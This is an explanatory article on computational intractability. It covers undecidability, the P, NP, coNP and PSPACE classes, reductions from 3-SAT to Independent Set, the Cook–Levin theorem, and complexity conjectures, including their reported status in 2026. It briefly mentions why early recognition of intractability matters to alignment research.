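# Computational intractability: recognizing in advance that a question is answerable in principle but not in practice

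## Answerable, unanswerable, and answerable only at impossible cost

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem. It grew out of computability theory, which asks only whether a computer could solve the problem at all. Together they divide questions into three kinds: those a computer can answer in a reasonable time, those no program can answer however long it runs, and those a known procedure would answer, but not before the stars burned out. Computer scientists call the third kind intractable. Intractability matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because several questions that alignment researchers would like to answer appear to be intractable.

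The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the time needed to answer a question is more than an engineering concern, even when the question is answerable in principle. The difference between ten seconds and twenty is a matter for engineers. But the gaps complexity theory studies are more like the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book, and he thinks a difference that large amounts to a difference in kind.

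### Problems, instances and running time

In this field, a problem is an infinite family of yes/no questions of the same form, and an instance is one of those questions. For example, "Is this whole number prime?" is a problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is an instance of it. An algorithm is a list of instructions precise enough for a machine to follow. It solves a problem if it stops with the right answer on every instance.

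Formal hardness is a property of a problem, meaning a whole family of questions, and never of a single instance. Any single yes-or-no question, such as whether 91 is prime, can be answered correctly by a one-line program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no", though nobody may know which. Difficulty arises only when the same program has to answer every question in the family correctly.

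The running time of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of the input's length, n. By convention, theorists count the worst case, which is the largest number of steps over all inputs of that length. When the input is a number, n is how many digits it has. A binary number of 60 digits can exceed the age of the universe in seconds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out. Looking for factors of such a number by trying every smaller number in turn is therefore hopeless. Euclid's algorithm, which finds out whether two numbers have a common factor, needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit.

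Theorists count an algorithm as efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed this standard in the mid-1960s. A problem is intractable if some algorithm solves it but none does so in polynomial time.

### Questions that no program can answer

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day. A general solution would be a checker, H, that reads the text of any program and any input and always returns the correct verdict, "stops" or "runs for ever".

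No program H can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. If H existed, we could use it to write another program, G, which takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. G then loops for ever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs for ever". When G runs on its own text, H is therefore wrong about G whichever answer it returns, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

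A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, however long it runs. Most authors credit Alan Turing with proving that the halting problem is undecidable, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many passages that do so. But the name "halting problem" dates only from the 1950s. Turing's paper, in print by January 1937, dealt with closely related problems, such as whether a machine will ever print a given symbol.

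Henry Gordon Rice, in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extended the result to almost everything one might want to know about what programs do. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an if-then-else statement, which a computer can easily check. For example, if an algorithm could decide whether any program eventually prints the word DELETE, we could use it to decide whether a program p halts on a given input. We would apply it to a wrapper that runs p on that input, discards anything p prints, and then prints DELETE. The wrapper prints DELETE exactly when p halts, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

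Many individual instances of an undecidable problem can still be solved. For example, software tools have automatically proved that certain Windows device-driver routines always finish. The theorem also assumes a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many internal states, so it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Halting is therefore decidable on such a machine, by running the program until it either stops or repeats a state. Marvin Minsky noted in 1967 that this is of little practical help. A machine with a million two-state components has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number about 300,000 digits long, so in the worst case the algorithm would take too long for anyone to see it finish.

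### Four classes of decidable problem

Complexity theorists sort decidable problems into classes according to the resources that solving them takes.

P, for polynomial time, contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in a polynomial number of steps. An algorithm can check whether any number occurs twice in a list, for example, by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. Even a crude sorting method that repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining number takes only about n² comparisons for n numbers.

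NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", and not, as people often assume, for "non-polynomial".) Its best-known member is satisfiability, or SAT. Given a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", does some setting of the variables make the formula true? In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a string of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins three variables, negated or not, by "or". Here is one with three variables:

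(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or not z)

Setting x and y to true satisfies it whatever z is, which is easy to check. Each clause rules out one of the eight settings; the first rules out the one where all three variables are false. So five settings work, and it would take eight different clauses of this kind to rule out all of them. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, and trying them one by one always gives the answer eventually.

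coNP is the mirror class, in which the no-answers have short checkable proofs. Its standard example is tautology: is this formula true under *every* setting? A single failing setting proves that the answer is no. To establish a yes, the obvious method is to go through all 2ⁿ settings, and nobody knows a form of proof that is always much shorter. Any claim that something never happens, on any input, has this shape.

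Proving that a route is the shortest possible can be much harder than checking its length. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 map units, which anyone with the data could verify by adding up the distances. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, researchers needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one processor, to prove that no shorter trip existed.

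PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Two-player games are the natural examples. In one such game, two players take turns setting the variables of the formula above. Verifier, who wants the formula to be true, sets x, then Falsifier, who wants it to be false, sets y, and then Verifier sets z. Verifier can force a win by making x true, which satisfies the first and last clauses, and z false, which satisfies the middle one. If Falsifier instead sets x and z and Verifier sets only y, Falsifier can force a win by making x false and then giving z the same value Verifier gave y.

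A program can settle a longer game by playing out the possible lines one at a time and reusing the same memory for each, so memory use stays small but the running time grows enormously. A winning strategy doesn't provide a short proof either, because it has to include a reply to everything the opponent might do. Board games present the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1980 theorem of Lichtenstein and Sipser that, for Go played on an n-by-n board for n² rounds, deciding whether the first player can force a win is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

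Every problem in P is also in NP and coNP, and PSPACE contains all three classes. Most researchers believe that the four classes differ, but whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. Whatever the answer, some decidable problems are certainly intractable. Theorems going back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965 prove that algorithms can always solve more problems when given sufficiently more time, so some problems solvable in exponential time lie outside P.

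### What exponential growth costs

Suppose a machine carries out 10¹⁸ steps a second, a realistic figure for the largest computers. The supercomputer ranking TOP500 (2026) put LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, first in June with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, and LineShine stayed first in November. Suppose this hypothetical machine runs two algorithms, one that needs n³ steps and one that needs 2ⁿ.

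| n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27,000 | 0.03 trillionths of a second | 1.07 × 10⁹ | a billionth of a second |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 trillionth of a second | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 300 | 27,000,000 | 27 trillionths of a second | 2.04 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁶⁴ years |

The exponential algorithm is usable at n = 30. At n = 100 it would take many thousands of years, and at n = 300 it would take vastly longer than the age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

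Better hardware hardly changes this. A machine a million times faster would cut the 40,000 years at n = 100 to about two weeks, but would again need 40,000 years at n = 120. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) puts the combined speed of all five hundred machines in the November ranking at 19.57 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Together, they could reach an n four higher than the example machine could in the same time.

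The table gives the running times of two algorithms, but the problems they solve may have faster ones. For 3-SAT, trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, and better methods exist; OpenAI and Anthropic both announced new ones in October 2026. Growth rates can also mislead at the sizes people care about. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but is useless on almost any input, while one that takes 2 to the power 0.000001n counts as inefficient but would easily beat an n² algorithm on inputs of ordinary length. It therefore helps to have a separate term, "practically unanswerable", for a question that needs more computation, at the size that matters, than anyone could ever have the resources for. Intractability is a common reason for this, but it describes only how the required computation grows, so whether a question is practically unanswerable also depends on the size of the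 input.

Kurt Gödel noticed the gap between the two kinds of "unanswerable" in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Twenty years earlier, Alonzo Church and Turing had shown that no procedure can decide which mathematical statements are provable. Gödel asked about proofs of at most n symbols. This version is decidable, because a computer can check whether any of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits encodes a proof. Aaronson remarks that if n is 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the computer finishes.

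### Recognizing the cost in advance

Gödel then imagined a machine that could do the same search in roughly n or n² steps. Mathematicians could pick a very large n, and if the machine found nothing, there would be "no reason to think further about the problem". They would have to run the search to get this reason to stop, whereas complexity theory sometimes provides one before the search begins.

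Advance recognition here means a justified judgement, made before anyone has answered a question, that nobody will answer it. The judgement is about how much computation an answer would take, not whether the answer is yes or no. Others can check the grounds for it, which are typically a proof and an estimate of how large the instance of interest is. The proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as another problem that people have long failed to solve efficiently, and theorists call the translation between the two a reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes seeking such a proof as common practice. When early attempts to find an efficient algorithm fail, researchers try to prove that the problem is among the hardest in NP.

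A long record of failure is a weaker ground for judging a problem intractable, because it contains no argument to check. Mathematicians worked on tests for prime numbers throughout the nineteenth and twentieth centuries before Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a polynomial-time algorithm in 2004. It would have been wrong to conclude from the long wait that no such algorithm existed. A judgement based on a proof that the problem is at least as hard as another can also be wrong, because the other problem may be easier than people thought, or the instance at hand may be one of the easy ones.

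Recognizing intractability early appeals to alignment researchers mainly because it could save them time. Suppose a group sets out to build a tool that certifies, for any large neural network, that the network behaves acceptably on every possible input. If no such tool could finish its work on networks of the relevant size, the group would much rather learn this in the first month than in the fifth year. It could then drop the goal, weaken it to a guarantee that covers most inputs or only those close to a given example, or reformulate it so that developers have to supply a safety argument that a computer can check, which removes the need to certify arbitrary networks. Claims that parts of alignment are undecidable, which usually rely on Rice's theorem, would be useful in the same way if they were correct. But if the group wrongly concluded that its goal was intractable, it would abandon a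 tool that it could have built.

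## How a reduction passes hardness from one problem to another

A reduction efficiently translates each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same yes-or-no answer. Suppose problem A reduces to problem B. Anyone with an efficient algorithm for B can then solve A efficiently by translating the instance of A and running the algorithm on the result. So if A has no efficient algorithm, B has none either. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require solving B or working out how long solving it takes.

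If translating A into B and solving B each take polynomial time, then doing one after the other also takes polynomial time. A translation that takes n² steps can write at most n² symbols, so an algorithm for B that takes m³ steps on m symbols will finish within (n²)³ = n⁶ steps. The longer input does weaken more precise lower bounds, though. If A needed 2ⁿ steps, this translation would only show that B needs about 2^√m steps on inputs of length m, since an instance of B that long may come from an instance of A with only √m symbols.

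To show that a new problem is hard, one has to translate a known hard problem into it. Translating the new problem into the hard one does not show that the new problem is hard, and Kevin Wayne (2005), in the lecture slides *Intractability I*, calls confusing the two directions the "novice mistake". For example, a programmer can easily express "does any number occur twice in this list?" as a satisfiability formula, but a computer can still answer the question quickly by sorting the list. The translation shows only that a program for satisfiability could answer it.

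### The first hard problem

A chain of reductions has to start somewhere, with a problem that is at least as hard as everything in NP. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, showed that satisfiability is such a problem. Every problem in NP comes with a checker, a program that verifies a proposed proof in polynomial time. Cook's method is to write out the statement "this checker accepts some proof for this input" as one long formula. (His own version uses a machine that guesses as it runs, which comes to the same thing.)

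It helps to picture the checker's run as a grid, in which each row shows the machine's memory at one step. The formula has a variable for every statement of the form "at step t, cell s contains symbol i", and further variables for the machine's internal state and the position of its reading head. Its clauses then require the following:

- at each step, every cell contains exactly one symbol, and the machine has one state and one head position;
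- the first row contains the input;
- each row follows from the row above by the machine's rules;
- the machine ends in an accepting state.

The clauses don't fix the contents of the cells that hold the proof. A setting of the variables that satisfies the formula is therefore a complete record of a successful check, and one exists exactly when the input has a valid proof. The formula stays fairly short because the machine changes only the cell under its head at each step, so each rule involves just a few variables. A check of 1,000 steps reaches at most 1,000 cells, so the grid has a million entries. With three symbols, the formula needs about four million variables, and doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that number.

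Cook wrote that he had evidence that satisfiability is difficult, but no lower bound on the time it takes. He added that a proof that it takes a long time would be a major breakthrough.

Leonid Levin, a student in Moscow, independently found much the same results. David Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, describes Levin's 1973 paper as two terse pages with no proofs, listing six problems to which every search of this kind reduces. One is a tiling puzzle, where the task is to fill a square grid with numbers so that each cell obeys rules about its four neighbours. This grid closely resembles the one in Cook's argument. The result is now called the Cook–Levin theorem.

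A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The coNP-complete problems, such as tautology, are defined the same way with coNP in place of NP. The names date from a poll by Donald Knuth, who had suggested "Herculean", "formidable" and "arduous". According to Johnson, Knuth gave up on all three in January 1974 in favour of a write-in, "NP-complete".

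After Cook and Levin, proving a problem NP-hard no longer required encoding a machine's computation. If A reduces to B and B reduces to C, then A reduces to C, so a single reduction from any NP-complete problem shows that a new problem is NP-hard. Richard Karp used this in 1972 to assemble a list of 21 NP-complete problems, of which Johnson counts 19 as additions. They included colouring a graph with few colours, finding a circuit that visits every point once, and packing a knapsack. In an introduction to a reprint of *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, Karp (2010) recalled that most of the reductions were easy to find, but that he could not prove the result for one of the circuit problems, and Eugene Lawler and Robert Tarjan supplied the proof.

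Karp claimed only that his theorems "strongly suggest, but do not imply" that the problems will remain intractable, as quoted in the blog Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2005).

### A reduction worked in full

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of the pairs. Independent Set is the problem of deciding, given a graph and a number k, whether the graph contains k vertices with no edge between any two of them. A host who wants to invite k people, no two of whom have quarrelled, faces this problem. It has no obvious connection with logic, but 3-SAT reduces to it. Take the three-clause formula from the previous section:

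(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or not z)

In the translation, which Wayne uses as a standard example, each of the nine entries in the formula becomes a vertex labelled with the number of its clause: x₁, y₁, z₁, then not-x₂, y₂, not-z₂, then x₃, not-y₃, not-z₃. Edges join the three vertices of each clause in a triangle. Edges also join every pair of vertices that contradict each other. There are six such pairs: not-x₂ with x₁ and with x₃, not-y₃ with y₁ and with y₂, and z₁ with not-z₂ and with not-z₃. The graph has nine vertices and 15 edges. The value of k is 3, the number of clauses.

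Suppose some setting of the variables satisfies the formula. Each clause then contains at least one true entry, so we can pick one from each. If x and y are true, for instance, we can pick x₁, y₂ and x₃. The chosen vertices lie in different triangles, and no two contradict each other because all are true under the same setting. Therefore no edge joins any two of them, and they form an independent set of size 3.

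Now suppose the graph has an independent set of size 3. It can include at most one vertex from each of the three triangles, so it has exactly one from each. Those entries can all be made true because no two of them contradict each other. Every clause then has a true entry, so the formula is satisfied. For example, the set y₁, not-z₂, not-z₃ makes y true and z false, and x can take either value.

A translation can easily pass only half of this test. If we had drawn the triangles but left out the six other edges, satisfiable formulas would still give graphs with a large enough independent set, but so would unsatisfiable ones, since any choice of one vertex per triangle would do. The formula made of all eight possible clauses on x, y and z has no satisfying setting, yet its eight separate triangles contain an independent set of size 8. With the contradiction edges added, the graph has no independent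 set of that size, so the answer is correctly no.

The translation is also quick. A formula with 1,000 clauses gives 3,000 vertices, and a computer has to compare about 4.5 million pairs to draw the edges. Further reductions can then start from Independent Set. In any graph, a set of vertices is independent exactly when the remaining vertices touch every edge. In the example, the six vertices outside an independent set of size 3 touch all 15 edges. So Vertex Cover, which asks whether some small set of vertices touches every edge, is NP-hard too.

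### What the verdict licenses

A cartoon sequence in Michael Garey and David Johnson's textbook *Computers and Intractability* (1979) is the best-known explanation of why such a proof is useful. An employee must find an efficient way to design "bandersnatches" and, after weeks of work, has found nothing much better than trying every design. He could tell his boss that he can't find an efficient algorithm because he is too dumb. He would prefer to say that no such algorithm is possible, but proving that can be as hard as finding one. With a proof that the bandersnatch problem is NP-complete, he can point to a crowd of experts and say, "I can't find an efficient algorithm, but neither can all these famous people."

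The joke contains a real argument. Failure to find an efficient algorithm for one problem is weak evidence that none exists, as the history of primality testing shows. But a reduction adds failures on other problems to the evidence. An efficient algorithm for the bandersnatch problem would also give efficient algorithms for satisfiability, knapsack packing and thousands of other problems, so everyone who failed to find one for any of those has in effect failed on bandersnatches too. The conclusion that the bandersnatch problem is intractable still depends on the belief that P ≠ NP, meaning that none of these problems has an efficient algorithm.

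In the blog post *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the theorist Lance Fortnow reads the cartoon as implying that one should give up on a problem once it is shown to be NP-complete. He objects that good software now solves or approximates many practical instances, so learning that a problem is NP-complete should be a starting point for trying other approaches. Garey and Johnson thought much the same. They wrote that the discovery is "usually just the beginning of work on that problem", and that the search for an efficient, exact algorithm should get low priority while people try special cases, methods that are usually fast, or looser requirements. In 2012, Johnson was still urging people to take the warning seriously, as he had rarely seen an algorithm for an NP-hard optimization problem that always found the best solution in seemingly polynomial time, even when tested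 only on real-world instances.

### Sorting problems mechanically

Finding a reduction takes some ingenuity, and it is hard to tell from a problem's appearance whether one exists. Wayne pairs easy problems with similar ones that are probably hard: shortest path with longest path, and 2-SAT, where each clause has two entries, with 3-SAT. A mechanical test would let us recognize hard problems in advance much more reliably.

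In 1978, Thomas Schaefer proved that every problem in one infinite family is either in P or NP-complete, and that six tests determine which. Each problem in the family is defined by a list of constraint types on true-or-false variables, such as "at least one of these three is true". The problem is to decide, given any collection of constraints of those types, whether some setting of the variables satisfies them all. If all the types on the list pass the same test, the problem is in P. Otherwise, it is NP-complete.

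Take the constraint "exactly one of these three is true". Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, it permits the settings 100, 010 and 001. Each test asks whether a certain setting is always permitted:

| Setting that must be permitted | Constraints that pass | Result for "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|
| All false | Any that hold when everything is false | 000, not permitted |
| All true | Any that hold when everything is true | 111, not permitted |
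| "And" of any two permitted settings | Clauses with at most one un-negated variable | 100 and 010 give 000 |
| "Or" of any two permitted settings | Clauses with at most one negated variable | 100 and 010 give 110 |
| Majority vote of any three | Clauses with at most two variables | 100, 010 and 001 give 000 |
| Parity of any three (true where an odd number are true) | Linear equations in arithmetic modulo 2 | 100, 010 and 001 give 111 |

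The constraint "exactly one of these three is true" fails every test, so the problem is NP-complete. Permitting 111 as well changes the constraint to "an odd number of these three are true", which passes the parity test and puts the problem in P. With this constraint alone, making every variable true is a solution. But the problem stays in P even if the list also includes "an even number of these three are true", because the constraints are linear equations that a computer can solve by eliminating one variable at a time.

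Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved in 2017 that the same division holds when the variables can take any fixed, finite number of values. Their result covers graph colouring, for example, which is in P with two colours and NP-complete with three. Their criterion again concerns ways of combining permitted settings into new ones, and a computer can check it for any given list of constraint types by a finite search.

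These theorems apply only when the constraints can be arranged in any way. Deciding whether a graph can be coloured with four colours is NP-complete, but the answer is always yes if the graph can be drawn with no edges crossing. The theorems also don't cover problems of a different form, such as most planning problems.

No mechanical test for intractability can work for every problem. No algorithm can even decide whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time. Given any program p and an input for it, one can write a program q that, on an input of length n, simulates p for n steps. If p stops within those steps, q then counts to 2ⁿ; otherwise q stops immediately. So q runs in polynomial time exactly when p never stops, and a test for polynomial running time would solve the halting problem.

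Assuming P ≠ NP, no algorithm can sort all problems in NP into easy and hard. For any program p, consider the problem "is this formula satisfiable, and does p stop within as many steps as the formula has symbols?" If p never stops, the answer is always no, and the problem is trivial. If p stops after a million steps, the problem is identical to satisfiability for all formulas of at least a million symbols, so it is NP-complete. An algorithm that could tell for every p whether this problem is easy or hard would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

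A method that often works may still exist, since this only rules out one that always works. Fortnow wrote in the same 2025 post that he could no longer think of problems that his undergraduates in introductory theory could solve and AI couldn't. Such courses usually cover reductions.

### Problems with neither an algorithm nor a hardness proof

Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P ≠ NP, then NP contains problems that are neither in P nor NP-complete. He constructed one from satisfiability by changing the answer to no for all inputs whose lengths fall in certain long ranges. The unchanged ranges are long enough to make every polynomial-time algorithm fail somewhere, and the changed ranges are long enough to make every possible reduction from satisfiability fail somewhere. Nobody would come across this problem in practice, but its existence means that failing to find a hardness proof doesn't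 show that a problem is easy.

Primality testing and graph isomorphism were the best-known unclassified problems. Cook could not classify either in 1971, and a year later Karp could not classify them or linear programming.

A factor is a short proof that a number isn't prime. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) dates to the mid-1970s the discovery that primes have short proofs too, which put primality testing in both NP and coNP. An NP-complete problem can't be in both unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt, so primality testing was unlikely to be proved NP-complete. In 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena announced a polynomial-time algorithm for it, which they published two years later.

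Garey and Johnson ended their book with twelve problems that no one had proved to be either in P or NP-complete. Johnson reports that by 2012, five had been shown to be in P and five to be NP-complete, while graph isomorphism and a scheduling problem for three processors were still unresolved.

Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their vertices. Software such as Brendan McKay's Nauty has long made it easy in practice, as *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026) points out. By 1980 Babai, Erdős and Selkow had a polynomial-time method that works for almost all random graphs. For decades, though, the best bound that held for every graph was roughly 2^√n steps for n vertices. László Babai then found an algorithm that runs in quasipolynomial time, in which the exponent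 of n grows only as fast as some power of log n. In November 2026 MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi and Mahdi JafariRaviz reduced that exponent to a constant multiple of log n in *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*.

Neither bound explains why the software is so fast. For a million vertices, with the unknown constants set to 1, the old bound is about 10³⁰¹ steps and the new one about 10¹²⁰. But Babai's result does make an NP-hardness proof very unlikely. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, every problem in NP, including 3-SAT, would have a quasipolynomial algorithm, which would be far faster than any known method for 3-SAT, even those announced in October 2026. No polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism is known either.

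## The conjectures a hardness verdict rests on

A reduction shows that a problem is hard only if the problem it starts from is hard, and for most problems of interest nobody has proved this. Theorists therefore start from conjectures. The first four in the table concern satisfiability and are ordered from weakest to strongest. Each implies the ones above it, so refuting a strong one does not refute the weaker ones. The other three are not part of this ordering.

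| Conjecture | Statement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | No algorithm solves satisfiability in polynomial time | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), 1990 | For every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on formulas of length L | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), 1999 | For some constant δ > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(δn) steps | Refuted, October 2026 |
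| Strong ETH | For every ε > 0 there is a clause size k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT with n variables in 2^((1−ε)n) steps | Refuted along with ETH |
| 3SUM hypothesis | For every ε > 0, no algorithm decides in n^(2−ε) steps whether three of n whole numbers add up to zero | Refuted, October 2026 |
| All-pairs-shortest-paths (APSP) hypothesis | For every ε > 0, no algorithm finds the distances between all pairs of points in an n-point network in n^(3−ε) steps | Refuted, October 2026 |
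| Unique Games Conjecture, 2002 | For all ε, δ > 0 there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to tell unique games where a share 1−ε of the constraints can hold together from those where at most a share δ can | Proved, October 2026 |

(In the 3SUM and APSP rows, the numbers and distances are whole numbers no larger than some fixed power of n.)

### What each conjecture buys

If P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. This limits running times less than people tend to assume, because it still allows an algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps, which isn't polynomial. With logarithms to base 2, such an algorithm would need about 2 × 10¹³ steps at n = 100. The example machine from the first section would finish those in 20 millionths of a second, but it would take 40,000 years to run 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

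SH closes most of this gap. It rules out running times of n^(log n), and even 2^√L, for formulas of length L. The lower bound also remains fairly strong after an inefficient reduction. If the reduction squares the input length, the bound is still nearly 2^√m, where m is the new length.

ETH was popular because it gave sharper estimates than P ≠ NP. Before October 2026 the best algorithms for 3-SAT took about 1.31ⁿ steps, and ETH allowed that base to fall further, though not arbitrarily close to 1. In Lance Fortnow's example, from Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg asks an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. With three billion users, the number of possible groups has more than 2,200 digits. But because 300 is fixed, trying every group among n users takes roughly n³⁰⁰ steps, which is a polynomial,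 so P ≠ NP doesn't show that the task is infeasible. ETH implied that for groups of k people the exponent must grow in proportion to k. Hundreds of studies relied on ETH, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, before OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it.

Strong ETH is the stronger conjecture that, as clauses get longer, trying every setting becomes close to the best possible method. Theorists have used it to draw conclusions about problems already in P, such as finding the edit distance between two strings, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A textbook method finds it in about n² steps for strings of length n. If strong ETH is true, no algorithm can do it in n^1.99 steps.

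The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses served the same purpose. Sorting the numbers and then searching solves 3SUM in about n² steps. Many geometry problems are at least as hard, such as deciding whether any three of n points lie on a line. The APSP hypothesis likewise implies a cubic lower bound for route-finding and other network problems. Both hypotheses concern problems in P, and neither is known to follow from P ≠ NP or to imply it.

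Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is about approximation. In a unique game, every variable takes one of k labels, and each constraint links two variables so that the label of one fixes the label of the other. For example, a, b and c might each take the value 0, 1 or 2, with 0 following 2. If the constraints are that b is one more than a, c is one more than b, and c equals a, any two can hold together but all three cannot. When all the constraints in a game can hold together, an algorithm can find the labels easily by guessing one, following the constraints to the rest, and trying another guess if that fails. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which almost all the constraints, but not all, can hold together from games in which almost none can.

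The conjecture implies many limits on approximation. For Vertex Cover, a simple method always finds a set at most twice as large as necessary by repeatedly picking an edge that nothing in the set touches yet and adding both its ends. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any constant factor below 2 is NP-hard.

In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow singled out strong ETH and Unique Games as shaky. He called them "quite strong" and thought nobody could be fully confident in them, but doubted that computer scientists would disprove them soon. Ten years later, one turned out to be false and the other true.

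### Why most experts believe P ≠ NP

One reason to believe P ≠ NP is the long record of failure, depicted in the bandersnatch cartoon, to find an efficient algorithm for any of what Fortnow puts at tens of thousands of equivalent problems. Such evidence has lost some weight since October 2026, because long failure also supported ETH and the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, which algorithms have refuted. But those refutations required much less than refuting P ≠ NP would. Refuting the APSP hypothesis took only an exponent slightly smaller than 3, whereas refuting P ≠ NP would take an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on every formula.

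Scott Aaronson set out a second argument in 2014, based on where efficient algorithms reach their limits rather than on how many attempts have failed. In a 3-SAT formula whose clauses each contain three different variables, a random setting satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average, and an efficient algorithm can always find a setting that does at least as well. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even when some setting satisfies every clause. Nothing about the efficient algorithm suggests that its guarantee should stop exactly where NP-hardness begins, yet the two limits meet in problem after problem and have never crossed. If they crossed for any problem, P would equal NP. We would expect them to meet without crossing if NP-hard problems really are hard, and it would be a strange coincidence otherwise.

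If P = NP, Gödel's machine for quickly finding any reasonably short proof would be possible, and most of today's cryptography would be broken. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, that whoever proved P = NP would collect seven million by using the result to solve the other six. It doesn't seem possible to Fortnow that an algorithm could always find the needle in a mostly unstructured haystack, though he grants that this isn't a proof. The intuition is weaker than it used to be, since AI systems now find proofs of famous theorems without P = NP, and Fortnow remarks that examples of real-world problems that still need it are running out. However, finding many proofs is much less than finding every short one.

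William Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, has polled researchers three times:

| Year of poll | P ≠ NP | P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 61% | 9% |
| 2012 | 83% | 9% |
| 2019 | 88% | 12% |

Among respondents who took a side, the share for P ≠ NP hardly changed across the three polls, at 87%, 90% and 88%. The rise in confidence looks steeper when all respondents are counted, because 22% gave no opinion in 2002. In 2019, the share was 99% among the respondents Gasarch counted as experts. The respondents volunteered, and all three polls came before the upsets of 2026.

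### Why a proof has been hard to find

A proof that P ≠ NP must rule out every efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems, including algorithms nobody has thought of. Two theorems explain why the obvious approaches don't work.

The first concerns relativization. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses programs only as black boxes, by running them and doing the opposite of what they predict. Such a proof remains valid if every program gains access to the same "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions of some fixed kind in one step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. An argument that holds for every oracle can't settle whether P equals NP, because it would give the wrong answer for one of those two. A proof has to use some fact about computation that stops being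 true when certain oracles are added.

The second barrier is natural proofs, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in 1994. Theorists had proved that certain restricted kinds of Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, cannot compute certain functions. These proofs typically identified a property that most functions have but that no function with a small circuit of the restricted kind has. An algorithm could also detect the property efficiently from a function's full table of outputs. A property like this for small Boolean circuits in general would distinguish truly random functions from random-looking functions that small circuits compute. Modern cryptography assumes that no efficient test can do this. If that assumption is right, no proof of this type can show that satisfiability needs large Boolean circuits.

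### What the proofs of autumn 2026 added

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She also noticed that the release includes direct proofs of NP-hardness for the conjecture's main applications. These proofs don't use unique games, so those hardness verdicts now have two separate supports.

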